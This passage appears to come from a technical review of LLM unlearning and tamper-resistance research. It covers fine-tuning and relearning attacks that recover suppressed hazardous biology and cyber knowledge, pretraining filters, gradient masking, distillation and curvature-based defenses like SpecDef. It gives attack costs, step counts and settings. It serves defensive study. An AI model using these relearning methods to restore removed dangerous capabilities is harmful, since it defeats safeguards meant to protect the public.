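*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) argues that fine-tuning attacks may teach the model the information they seem to recover, and that results depend on the format of the data. Testing on held-out facts largely answers the first objection if the facts are independent, and giving the original model the same retraining controls for practice with the format. To check independence, Deeb and Roger took a model that had never seen the random birthdays, trained it on some of them,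 and tested it on the others. Its best score was 31.2%, which is a little above chance, as the best of many runs usually is. They had no such control for the pretraining facts, which would have required a model pretrained on data with those facts filtered out.

### Why planted facts are easier to remove

The results differed on Random Birthdays, where RMU still had a high recovery rate but gradient difference and training on incorrect answers had rates below 35%, not far from chance. Deeb and Roger at first recovered these facts too, but their data contained duplicate names with different birthdays, and the recovery disappeared when they fixed the error.

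A stress test suggests that retraining can uncover planted facts when they are still in the weights. The researchers planted birthdays by training only the first half of the layers, then unlearned them by training only the second half, so the facts had to remain in the weights. They also had the model retain other birthdays, so unlearning had to hide specific people's dates rather than birthdays in general. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining quickly restored it to 83%. The low recovery in the ordinary birthday experiment therefore probably reflects real removal.

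Fine-tuning probably changes a model only superficially, in a way that unlearning can reverse. In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested models that process both images and text, comparing real faces and landmarks known from pretraining with invented ones planted by fine-tuning. Under identical unlearning settings, knowledge of the planted items collapsed within the first pass over the data, while pretrained knowledge declined much more slowly. They also prove that a developer can remove planted facts without damaging other knowledge by restoring the weights from before the planting. No such earlier version exists for pretrained knowledge, and under their assumptions, forgetting enough of it always damages other knowledge.

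Planted facts may also fade for reasons unrelated to the unlearning method. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, notes that models tend to forget recently learned material during any further training, which makes the effect of unlearning hard to isolate. Many benchmarks still use planted facts, so good results on them are weak evidence that a method removes hazardous knowledge learned in pretraining.

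### Forgotten images that return

*From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) studied image classifiers small enough to retrain from scratch without the forgotten data, which provided a control. In the main experiment, the classifier had to forget 500 of the 5,000 airplane pictures in its training set. The researchers chose atypical pictures because a classifier recognizes a typical airplane even without having trained on that picture.

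After unlearning, accuracy on the forgotten pictures fell to around 50%, close to the control's. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on only the retained pictures, and with several unlearning methods, accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose to nearly 100%. The control had the same training and stayed just under 50%, so the rise could not have come from the retained pictures alone. The results were similar when the 500 pictures came from all ten classes.

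Language models show similar effects. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on material from the biology part of WMDP can restore unlearned cybersecurity knowledge, and that fine-tuning on the cybersecurity part can restore unlearned biology knowledge. Biology texts are unlikely to teach a model much about hacking, so the cybersecurity knowledge was probably still in the weights. In *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026), fine-tuning on 400 ordinary instruction-following examples raised the success rate of harmful requests to about 40%.

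Siddiqui and colleagues found that the Euclidean distance between the original and unlearned weights (the square root of the summed squared changes) predicted which models would resist reversal. The methods that had moved the weights least were the easiest to reverse. Adding random noise to every weight and then repairing the model on the retained pictures made models much more resistant, as did rewarding distance directly during training. But the most resistant models were also the least accurate on new pictures.

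Distance is a poor guide on its own, since random damage also moves the weights a long way. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) propose a score that is high when the changes fall on weights that matter more for the forgotten text than for the retained text. Across 30 unlearned language models, the score's rank correlation with the amount relearned was −0.78, compared with −0.36 for distance. (A correlation of −1 would mean that a higher score always went with less relearning.) These models had learned the forgotten facts by fine-tuning, so the result may not carry over to knowledge learned in pretraining.

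Chen and colleagues explain the pattern by noting that the gradient for a weight is proportional to the activation that feeds into it. If retained text never activates that input, training on that text cannot change the weight, and any edit there survives. This holds whether the edit hides a fact or erases it, so resistance to training on harmless data is weaker evidence of removal than a low score after training on other forgotten facts.

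### Newer unlearning methods

Researchers have since repeated the held-out test with methods designed to pass it. Yang and colleagues had a 3-billion-parameter Llama model unlearn facts about celebrities, then retrained it on a tenth of them. Accuracy on the other facts rose from zero to 68% when the model had unlearned them through gradient ascent, and to 53% when it had used RMU. Their own method, which penalizes growth in the suppressing neurons, held accuracy to 15%. On a Qwen model, though, accuracy with the same method reached 29% after retraining on three tenths of the facts.

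Sondej and Yang (2025) offer an explanation for the failures in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*. By their measure, making a model unlearn that the capital of France is Paris weakens its knowledge that the capital of Spain is Madrid 84% as strongly. Most of the change affects general features that both facts share. The attacker's data use those features too, so fine-tuning repairs them and the forgotten fact comes back. In 50 unlearning runs, whatever a model forgot before its loss on retained text had risen by 0.1% stayed forgotten under attack. Later forgetting was usually reversible, and Deeb and Roger had allowed 5% damage.

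CIR therefore removes the directions common to many texts from the activations and gradients before computing each update. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds a related step, MCU, which keeps the unlearning loss itself away from the directions in which activations vary most. The table gives the paper's results for Llama-3.1-8B, as accuracy on the held-out facts. MLP Breaking is an unlearning loss that pushes the outputs of the MLP layers away from their original values.

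| Method | WMDP-Bio, before retraining | WMDP-Bio, after | Years, before retraining | Years, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 26.7% | 49.8% | 33.0% | 64.3% |
| MLP Breaking | 29.9% | 58.8% | 27.0% | 51.5% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 22.1% | 29.7% | 32.7% | 39.4% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 22.8% | 26.4% | 25.9% | 30.9% |

The original model scored 64.0% on WMDP-Bio and 68.4% on Years. RMU fails here much as it did in 2024, but the best combination makes real progress, staying close to the guessing level while lowering the MMLU score by less than two points. But small differences between the best methods mean little because the test sets are small. Sondej and Yang reported results on 112 biology questions, and a fifth of those is only 22. Scores from guessing on 22 questions have a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points.

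Whether the best combination removes facts or only slows their return is less clear. Xiao and colleagues derive an approximate formula for how much of the change along a direction k the attacker reverses in T steps:

$$\text{recovery}_k \approx 1 - e^{-c\sigma_k^2 T}$$

Here σₖ² is the variance of the activations along that direction and c is a constant. If cσₖ² is 0.1, the attacker reverses 90% of the change in 23 steps. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this takes about 23,000 steps. By this formula, MCU obstructs optimization, since recovery still approaches 100% with enough steps. Xiao and colleagues separately argue that gradients along the low-variance directions average out, so even unlimited training could not reliably rebuild them. Their experiments used a bounded attack, so they cannot settle whether unlimited training would succeed.

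Deeb and Roger acknowledge that although a high score on V shows that facts were hidden, a low score doesn't prove that they are gone. If a method hid every fact in a different part of the network, uncovering some might not uncover the rest. A low score can also come from a broken model. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found that RMU models regained about 27 percentage points of accuracy under a modest relearning attack, and warns that some apparent resistance is only general collapse.

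Hidden knowledge can also be tested for by copying a model's behavior without its weights. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) trained a randomly initialized network to imitate an unlearned model. The copy behaved the same way but relearned the removed knowledge much more slowly, so the original's weights must have held something useful to an attacker that its outputs did not pass on.

### Is true removal necessary?

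Some researchers use a looser definition of erasure. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) counts knowledge as concealed rather than erased only if a prompt or trigger can recover it without changing the weights, and so classifies RMU as erasure. That definition may be reasonable for a model that users can access only through a company's interface, although Zhang and colleagues did recover some answers from RMU models with prompts. It is far too lenient for open weights. By contrast, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) requires the unlearned model to be equivalent to one trained from scratch without the data, and calls this an open challenge for large language models.

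The main argument for requiring that knowledge be removed rather than hidden is that hiding has to withstand every recovery method, including ones nobody has thought of yet. Removal works against all of them, provided the attacker doesn't already have the facts. Hidden knowledge can also resurface when ordinary users fine-tune a model for harmless purposes. Developers also find it hard to judge how well knowledge is hidden, since attacks may fail only because the testers weren't good enough.

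Deeb and Roger concede that safety may not require removing information, and that making it sufficiently hard to reach could be enough. A defense that prevents learning also covers attackers who supply the information themselves, which removal does not. In the example with 500 facts, the model with nothing left to uncover still learned all 400 facts in the attacker's data. An attacker could likewise teach a model from a good textbook, and Rosati and colleagues construct a case in which a model with zero mutual information at release recovers in a single gradient step. The held-out test also works only for separate facts, because a skill such as programming is hard to divide into parts that reveal nothing about one another.

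Removal is thus the better goal when the facts are hard to find elsewhere, and preventing learning matters more when the attacker can supply them. Deeb and Roger recommend that researchers state whether a method is meant to remove information or only make it harder to access. A method meant for removal should then be evaluated with the held-out test, using facts from pretraining and a thorough search for the attacker's best settings.

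## Keeping harmful knowledge out during pretraining

A developer can filter harmful documents out of the pretraining data so that it doesn't have to erase harmful knowledge later. The resulting model should resemble model A, which never saw the safe's code. But Casper and colleagues point out that the developer may not discover a bad filter until the end of a long training run, and may then have to start over.

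In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on biology. They trained language models from scratch, some with documents related to biological threats and some without, and then attacked them all in the same way.

### The filter

A pretraining dataset contains hundreds of millions of documents, so the filter begins with a check that takes very little compute. O'Brien and colleagues used Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to extract key terms from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology that accompany the WMDP-Bio test. Any pretraining document with fewer than two of these terms stays in the training data. This text search cleared 91.58% of the documents.

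The rest can go to a classifier, which the researchers made by fine-tuning a small language model, ModernBERT-Large, on 198,184 labeled documents. It estimates the probability that a document is hazardous, and the filter drops any document whose probability is above a threshold. Running the classifier took an estimated 0.83% of the computation needed to train the main language model.

For the main phase of pretraining, the researchers dropped every document with two or more listed terms, which removed 8.42% of the documents. They used the classifier for only one of the two filtered models, and only in the last phase of training, which uses a smaller set of higher-quality text. In that phase, the classifier reduced the share of documents removed from 9.36% to 4.96%.

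The researchers preferred removing too much text to removing too little. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the classifier catches 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. The keyword list alone presumably discards even more harmless text.

The researchers trained each model, which has 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. For the filtered models, they reused some of the remaining documents to reach the same total. They stopped there because the unfiltered model had reached 50% on WMDP-Bio. Stopping at that point left all of these models weaker than other open models of their size.

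### What the filtered models knew

Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, so a score of 50% is less impressive than it sounds. O'Brien and colleagues therefore made two stricter versions of the test. One keeps only the 868 multiple-choice questions that other models could not guess from the options alone. The other has 1,076 questions and makes the model rate each answer without seeing the alternatives.

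The filtered models scored no better than chance when they had to rate answers separately. On the multiple-choice version, they scored lower than the unfiltered model, as intended, but higher than models protected by circuit breaking, which developers apply after pretraining. Circuit breaking trains low-rank adapters to make the model's activations on harmful text orthogonal to the original ones, while leaving its activations on harmless text unchanged.

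Filtering did not appear to reduce general ability. The researchers found no overall decline on tests of physical common sense, reading comprehension and the parts of MMLU outside biology.

### Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning

The main attack was two passes over the same 24,453 documents that had supplied the keywords, totaling 305 million tokens and about 10,000 steps. The filtered models still resisted at the end. O'Brien and colleagues report a more than tenfold improvement over safeguards added after pretraining.

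Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, which had evidently only hidden the knowledge, but left the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology unchanged.

The main attack probably failed because the model had too much to learn, even though the attacker's data contained the missing knowledge. An attacker who knows a safe's code can teach it to model A quickly, but this attacker had to teach a whole field. If the documents removed from the main phase were of average length, they held about 42 billion tokens, over a hundred times as many as the attacker used. Much of that text was harmless, but a model probably still needs to be trained on most facts many times, in different wordings, before it can answer questions about them. If this explanation is right, the defense lasts as long as it takes the model to learn the field from a small set of documents, and more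 documents or more passes over them should shorten or end it.

The figure of 10,000 steps may also overstate how well the defense works. The researchers ran four attacks, two on all the weights and two with low-rank adapters, and reported the average rather than the fastest. All four used the same learning rate. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that other attacks could well do better. Researchers reanalyzed the models in 2026.

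Computation isn't much of a barrier either, since the attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs. O'Brien and colleagues expect finding good data to be the attacker's main difficulty. WMDP's creators spent over $200,000 on its datasets and tests, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a comparable set of training documents could cost tens of thousands of dollars. Dangerous material might be harder to assemble than this harmless stand-in, but nobody has measured how an attack's success depends on the effort put into its data.

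### Facts supplied in the prompt

A model can use a fact that isn't in its weights if the fact is in the prompt. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. Each question was meant to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for anyone who had the abstract. When the abstract was in the prompt, the filtered models did well, and so did the unfiltered one. Filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to read a scientific text and apply it.

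Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model largely solved this problem, because it also scrambles the processing of harmful text in the prompt. The combination also protected better than filtering alone against an attack that puts 16 solved questions in the prompt and an attack that alters the model's activations directly. Circuit breaking added little if any protection against fine-tuning.

But if an attacker fine-tuned the model and also supplied the abstracts, every defense failed, including the combinations, as one would expect from the separate results. Fine-tuning removes the circuit breaking that stops the model from using the abstracts. Filtering survives fine-tuning but does not protect against facts in the prompt.

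How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants from the model. O'Brien and colleagues argue that if the dangerous information is easy to look up, the attacker could read it without the model's help. That is true of a single fact, but an attacker may need a model to explain a difficult paper or combine several, and the filtered models may still be able to do that.

The researchers also tried teaching the models falsehoods. They had Claude rewrite the hazardous documents with errors, some subtle and some blatant, and mixed the results into the last phase of training. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone and often raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions. They guess that even false text about biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to pick out likely answers.

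### Confining knowledge to weights that can be deleted

A filter gives no protection against the harmful documents that it misses. Shilov and colleagues try to solve this with selective gradient masking, which lets the model train on harmful text but restricts where the knowledge can go. It works as follows:

1. Before training, the developer reserves a small part of every layer for the unwanted subject, for example biology.
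2. When the model trains on a document labeled as biology, the developer computes the gradient as usual and then sets it to zero for all the other weights. Only the reserved weights change.
3. When the model trains on a document labeled as safe, the reserved weights are temporarily zero, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
4. On documents with no clear label, training proceeds normally and can change any weight.
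5. After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero.

The method depends on how training on unlabeled documents changes the model. Once the reserved weights have begun to specialize in biology, they contribute most to the model's predictions on any biology text, so training on that text changes them most. If the labeling misses a biology document, the model therefore still stores most of what it learns from that document in the weights that the developer will delete.

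Shilov and colleagues tested this by trying to remove Spanish from a small model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. In one run they left 20% of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabeled. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 Spanish tokens. Less than 1% of the unlabeled Spanish had leaked into the rest of the network, whereas a filter that missed the same text would have let all of it through. Leakage shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights, though all of these are tiny by current standards.

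For a more realistic test, the researchers trained models with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. They compared masking with a weak filter, which dropped only the articles classified as biology, and a strict filter, which also dropped medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Then they fine-tuned each model on equal parts biology and other text until its biology loss fell to that of an unfiltered model. The table also includes a model unlearned with RMU.

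| Method | Steps to recover | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

Biology made up 3.7% of the 3.7 billion training tokens, or about 137 million. Undoing masking or strict filtering therefore took the attacker two thirds as much biology text as the original training, while undoing RMU took only a tenth as much. Relearning after masking or filtering is close to learning the subject from scratch, which is probably the most that removal can achieve against an attacker who has the data.

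These step counts can't be compared directly with those in *Deep Ignorance*. Each step here covered 260,000 tokens of biology, about eight times as many tokens as a whole batch in the *Deep Ignorance* attack. At that smaller batch size, 92 million tokens would take about 2,800 steps.

Some of the masked model's resistance may also come from its being slightly worse overall. Shilov and colleagues compared it with a weakly filtered model whose training they had stopped early so that both were equally good on other subjects. The two models relearned biology at about the same rate in the later stages.

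They measured the side effects by how much less training an unfiltered model would need to perform equally well. On general subjects, the masked model matched an unfiltered one with 5% less training. On medicine, chemistry and environmental science, it matched one with 38% less, compared with 7% less for the weak filter and 67% less for the strict one. Masking preserves more knowledge of neighboring subjects than strict filtering does, while removing at least as much biology.

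A developer could also keep the pre-deletion version for trusted users such as medical researchers, getting two models from one training run. But in the standard setup, that version is poor at biology because it learned the subject with so few weights. Looser masking makes it considerably better at biology and still allows strong removal afterward.

The models were too small to score meaningfully on WMDP, so all these results measure loss rather than the ability to answer dangerous questions. Shilov and colleagues expect masked models to be as vulnerable as filtered ones to facts supplied in the prompt.

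### Distilling an unlearned model into a fresh one

Filtering and masking require the developer to choose the unwanted subject before pretraining. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* instead starts from a finished model and combines unlearning with distillation, which trains one model (the student) to imitate the outputs of another (the teacher).

An experiment in the paper shows why the student has to be randomly initialized. The researchers trained one small model on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model on text in both languages until their outputs were almost identical. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster, which made it a real case of model B. A randomly initialized network trained to imitate the same outputs was about as slow as the English-only model.

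A developer who wants to remove a capability usually lacks a model that never learned it, so the method creates a substitute. First, the developer applies an ordinary unlearning method to the finished model. One such method trains the model to assign equal probability to every possible next token when the text is on the unwanted subject. The developer then trains a new network to match the unlearned model's probabilities on a large body of unlabeled text. The new network learns only from these outputs, which reveal little of any unwanted knowledge still in the unlearned model's weights.

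The unlearned model's outputs must reveal little of the removed knowledge. In an experiment on removing multiplication and division, a model unlearned with RMU still answered 6.8% of those problems correctly, compared with 1.3% for the method that evens out the probabilities. The student trained on the RMU model's outputs was also less resistant to relearning.

Training a fresh network costs a great deal, so the researchers also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it through distillation:

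$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here θ with the subscript "suppressed" stands for the unlearned model's weights, N is random noise, β sets the scale of the noise and α sets how much of the original to replace. With α at 0 nothing changes, and with both α and β at 1 the network is completely random. Higher values of α made relearning slower but required more training to restore the model's other abilities. At the strongest setting, the repaired model was as resistant to relearning as one retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80% of the computation. The developer had to label only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

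The paper reports relearning as curves over 500 steps and gives no recovery times. The researchers tried ten learning rates and, at each point, kept the best result for the attacker, a stricter standard than the average in *Deep Ignorance*. But the Korean attack used only about 8 million tokens, less than 1% of the Korean in the bilingual model's training. The students started relearning Korean as slowly as a model that had never seen it. This doesn't establish how they would respond to a longer attack.

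Results were weaker on a standard model, Google's small Gemma-2-2B. The damage-and-repair method slowed the relearning of hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge but lowered the MMLU score by 4.88%. Other unlearning methods offered a similar trade-off. The researchers attribute the weaker results to insufficient repair, since they distilled on text equal to 0.015% of the model's pretraining data.

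### Harmful abilities that permitted data can teach

Each of these methods requires someone to identify the text or questions that the harmful ability depends on, which is easier for some harms than others. Casper and colleagues review the evidence and conclude that filtering works when it removes an entire field of science or engineering, but has not given lasting protection against toxic language, compliance with harmful requests, or knowledge of narrow scientific topics. They also cite OpenAI's finding that the filtering used for gpt-oss was ineffective, though it is hard to tell why because developers publish so little about their filters.

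O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the difference is between knowledge and tendencies. A precise fact about a virus appears in few documents, and a model that has read none of them cannot state it. Being rude or obedient requires no particular fact, so a model can learn it from almost any text.

Hacking falls somewhere in between, because it requires specialized knowledge but also depends on general skill with code. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, after removing material related to cyberattacks from its training. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the model solved 81% of the tasks on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws. A version trained with that material solved 90.5%, and the earlier Kimi K3 solved 33.3%. The full training had therefore added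 57 points to K3's score, and 48 of them remained after the removal.

The comparison is not a clean test of pretraining filters. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of K3, so whatever K3 had learned about hacking in pretraining was already in the weights. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company removed security-related data from two later stages, the general training text added after pretraining and the reinforcement learning tasks. Some hacking material may also have slipped through the filtering.

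Even so, the remaining improvement most likely comes from the general coding data, which Moonshot kept. Maier notes that hacking ability had risen steadily as the company scaled up training, although nobody had tried to teach it. A programmer who understands software well enough to repair it is also well placed to find out how it breaks. Casper and colleagues list such closely linked abilities among the open problems for data filtering. A developer that removed everything useful to a hacker would probably be left with a model that couldn't program.

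## Shaping the loss so that gradient descent is slow or unstable

A developer that cannot delete a harmful ability without losing useful ones can leave the knowledge in the weights and make the model hard to train. Model B, which still stored the safe's code, was an example. Several methods do this by changing the shape of the loss around the released weights so that gradient descent on harmful data makes little progress or becomes unstable.

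### Why curvature limits the learning rate

Suppose a model has only two weights, x and y, and the attacker's loss is lowest when both are zero:

$$\mathcal{L}(x,y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sigma_{\max}x^2 + \sigma_{\min}y^2\right)$$

The curvature is σ_max along x and a smaller σ_min along y, so the loss looks like a long valley with steep sides and a gently sloping floor. The gradient is σ_max x in the first direction and σ_min y in the second, so a step with learning rate η gives

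$$x_{t+1} = (1-\eta\sigma_{\max})\,x_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = (1-\eta\sigma_{\min})\,y_t$$

Both weights have to use the same learning rate. As with a single weight, x overshoots by more each time if η is above 2/σ_max, even though a much higher rate would be stable for y.

At a learning rate of 1/σ_max, x reaches zero in one step, but each step only multiplies y by 1 − 1/κ, where κ = σ_max/σ_min is the condition number. Reducing y to 1% of its starting value takes about 458 steps when κ is 100 and about 46,000 when κ is 10,000. The best fixed learning rate would only halve these step counts.

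Better optimizers weaken the effect. Rosati and colleagues' paper on the limits of convergence-rate control uses the known result for Nesterov's method, which adds momentum to gradient descent. The number of steps within which the method is guaranteed to converge grows with the square root of the largest curvature, so if that curvature increases a hundredfold, the attacker needs only ten times as many steps. Newton's method, which divides the gradient by the curvature in every direction, would solve the two-weight example in one step whatever κ is. But the Hessian of a model with 8 billion weights has 64 billion billion entries, so in practice attackers have to approximate it.

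Adam, which rescales the step for each weight separately, would also do well in this example because the steep and gentle directions each involve only one weight. In a real network, those directions usually involve many weights, so rescaling each weight separately helps less.

### Condition-number immunization

Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, used this effect to define an immunized model. They consider an attacker who keeps most of the model fixed. The fixed part, called the feature extractor, turns each input into a list of features, and the attacker trains only a linear classifier on top of them. In the theory, the extractor is itself linear, so it is just a matrix θ, and the loss is the squared error. If the rows of a matrix X_H are the harmful inputs, the Hessian of the attacker's loss is, up to a constant factor,

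$$H_H(\theta) = \theta^\top X_H^\top X_H\,\theta$$

The developer chooses θ and so has some control over the curvature that the attacker will face. An extractor counts as immunized if it meets three conditions:

- The condition number of the harmful task is much larger than it would be if the attacker trained on the raw inputs.
- The condition number of the developer's own task is no larger than it would be on the raw inputs.
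- The model still performs about as well on the developer's own task.

One matrix can satisfy the first two conditions together. Suppose each input has two uncorrelated features with mean zero. In the harmful data both features have variance 1, so the condition number κ is 1. In the harmless data the variances are 1 and 100, so κ is 100. An extractor that multiplies the first feature by 10 multiplies its variance by 100. The harmless variances become 100 and 100, which lowers κ to 1, and the harmful variances become 100 and 1, which raises κ to 100.

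Zheng and colleagues show that an extractor's effect on a dataset's condition number depends on the angles between the extractor's main directions and those of the dataset. If both datasets had varied in the same way, any extractor would have changed both condition numbers alike. This is a problem for closely related abilities such as programming and hacking, whose data probably vary in similar ways.

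To find a suitable θ, they add two penalties to the ordinary training loss. For a full-rank matrix S with k singular values, from the largest σ₁ to the smallest σ_k, the penalties are

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{well}}(S) = \frac{1}{2}\Big(\sigma_1^2 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_i\sigma_i^2\Big), \qquad \mathcal{R}_{\text{ill}}(S) = \frac{2}{\frac{1}{k}\sum_i\sigma_i^2 - \sigma_k^2}$$

The first penalty is zero when all singular values are equal, so minimizing it on the harmless Hessian evens out the curvature. The second shrinks as the smallest singular value falls further below the average, so minimizing it on the harmful Hessian makes the curvature more uneven. Zheng and colleagues prove that a small enough gradient step on either penalty moves the condition number in the intended direction if no other singular value ties with the extreme one. They acknowledge that the guarantee may not hold when the developer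 trains on both penalties and the ordinary loss together.

In the paper's first experiment, the developer's task was to predict the lot area of houses from 79 features, and predicting their sale price stood in for a harmful task. Immunization multiplied the condition number of the harmful task by 19 and divided that of the developer's task by about the same factor. The paper combines the two changes into an immunization ratio of 356, but only the increase in the harmful task's condition number slows the attacker. In a second experiment, on handwritten digits, recognizing one digit was the harmful task and recognizing another was the developer's. The method worked for all 90 pairs of digits, raising the harmful task's condition number about sixfold on average.

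The researchers also tried the method on two image classifiers pretrained on ImageNet, although the theory does not cover nonlinear networks. The harmful tasks were recognizing car models and guessing the country where a photo was taken. For ResNet18, the harmful condition number rose by factors of only 2.4 and 3.3 for the two tasks, and ImageNet accuracy fell from 68.2% to 62.4% and 65.0%. The results were better for a vision transformer, with factors of 7.9 and 20.9 and a slight gain in ImageNet accuracy. Fine-tuning on the car images became slower for both models.

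This method leaves the harmful information in place. The theoretical guarantee of full performance on the developer's task assumes that θ is invertible. In that case, the features retain everything in the inputs, and the attacker's classifier can eventually reach the same minimum loss as before. With a squared loss, the attacker doesn't need gradient descent, because linear regression has an exact solution. An attacker could also train the extractor, which would change the curvature the developer designed.

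### Spectral deformation

Rosati and colleagues designed spectral deformation (SpecDef) to resist attackers who train the whole model. They chose to target the curvature of the loss after considering other ways to slow training. Releasing the model at a poor local minimum is impractical because such minima are rare in large networks, hard to find and easy to escape with a little noise. Moving the weights farther from any harmful solution is also difficult, because pretrained weights are already close to good solutions for most tasks.

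Since nobody can compute the full Hessian of a large language model, they derived a lower bound on its largest singular value from the weight matrices, which are easy to analyze. The singular values of a weight matrix measure how much it stretches vectors in different directions. If a block of the Hessian is a product of three matrices A, B and C, with the weight matrix B in the middle, then

$$\sigma_{\max}(H) \ge s_B\,\left(s_A\,s_C\,\cos\varphi\,\cos\psi\right)$$

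where H is the Hessian, s_B is the largest singular value of B, and s_A and s_C can be any singular values of A and C. A and C depend on the data and on the rest of the network. The cosines, which depend on the choice of s_A and s_C, measure how well the directions of the three matrices line up. As long as the other factors do not shrink to compensate, a developer can raise the curvature as far as it likes by raising the largest singular value of B.

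Doing only that would ruin the model, so SpecDef also inserts a layer that cancels the change. It uses the singular value decomposition W = UΣVᵀ, in which Σ contains the singular values, and multiplies the largest ones by a factor α to get Σ̃. The original matrix then equals a product of two:

$$W = \left(U\Sigma\tilde{\Sigma}^{-1}U^\top\right)\left(U\tilde{\Sigma}V^\top\right)$$

The right-hand factor replaces the original layer, and the left-hand factor is the new layer. This reparameterization leaves every output unchanged, apart from rounding errors.

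To see why SpecDef disrupts training, suppose a layer multiplies its input by 2. SpecDef might replace it with a layer that multiplies by 2,000, followed by an inserted layer that multiplies by 0.001. Adding 0.0001 to the original weight would change the product by 0.0001, but adding the same amount to the inserted weight changes it by 0.2. For a squared loss, the curvature along the inserted weight is 4 million times the curvature along the original one. A learning rate that suits the rest of the network makes the inserted weight overshoot by a wide margin, while a rate low enough for this weight barely changes the others.

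The proof in the paper's appendix looks for higher curvature in the pair of layers on either side of the change, but the inserted layer cancels the inflation for that pair. The numerical check instead uses the inserted layer and the layer before the change, where nothing cancels the inflation. In those small test networks, the largest curvature rose roughly in proportion to the inflated singular value.

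In most of the language-model experiments, the researchers inflated the 25 largest singular values in each of five randomly chosen layers. Modifying ten layers of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took less than 15 seconds. Even with a multiplier of a billion, scores on standard tests changed by at most one point. RepNoise, in contrast, requires a training run and careful tuning.

### SpecDef against ordinary training

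Rosati and colleagues ran two kinds of attack on Llama-3.1-8B models: relearning WMDP-Bio after an unlearning method called ELM, and harmful fine-tuning on BeaverTails. They trained with AdamW at five learning rates, from 0.000001 to 0.00003, with three runs at each. A run ended when the attack passed a score of 60% or when the model's perplexity on ordinary text doubled, which they counted as divergence. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so doubling it adds 0.69 to the loss.

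The table shows at how many of the five learning rates all three runs diverged.

| Multiplier α | Relearning WMDP-Bio | Harmful fine-tuning on BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4 | 0 |
| 2,500 | 5 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 5 | 0 |
| 7,500 | 5 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 5 | 5 |

With a multiplier of a million, every run diverged within ten steps. None of the earlier defenses that the researchers tested withstood the whole range of learning rates.

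A multiplier that is too small can make a model easier to attack. With a multiplier of 10,000, at four of the five learning rates, at least one BeaverTails run passed 60% within a few dozen steps, before it diverged. The same attack on the original model needed 293 steps at the lowest rate. The clearest case came from adding SpecDef to a RepNoise model. At the lowest learning rate, RepNoise alone held the harmfulness score to 0.10 for 2,597 steps. Adding SpecDef with a multiplier of 1,000 let the score reach 0.71 after about 40 steps, and no run diverged. The inserted weight explains this too, because it makes the changes at each step larger, which speeds up learning until the changes are large enough to cause instability.

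The experiments leave some doubt about how lasting the protection is. The researchers stopped each run when perplexity had doubled, which is serious damage, but a model might recover from it with more training. The five learning rates they used were also the ones at which the unmodified model learns. In the example with the factors 2,000 and 0.001, the inserted weight could still learn at a rate far below those five, so lower rates would be a harder test.

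The results carried over to gpt-oss-20b, which the researchers attacked with low-rank adapters at three learning rates. Without SpecDef, the harmfulness score passed 60% after 193 to 580 steps. A multiplier of 1,000 did not reliably stop the attack, but at 10,000 every run diverged within ten steps.

Even optimizers that take curvature into account, which should in principle cope better, diverged when the multiplier was high enough. Sophia and AdaHessian estimate the curvature along each weight and take smaller steps where it is high. All Sophia runs diverged at a multiplier of 1,000, and all AdaHessian runs at 10,000. Muon, which evens out the singular values of each update, was the most effective of the three. With a multiplier of 1,000 and the highest of Muon's three learning rates, the model relearned WMDP-Bio in 140 steps on average, fewer than the 316 needed without SpecDef. All Muon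 runs diverged at 100,000. Rosati and colleagues attribute these failures to errors in the approximations and to the curvature changing during a step.

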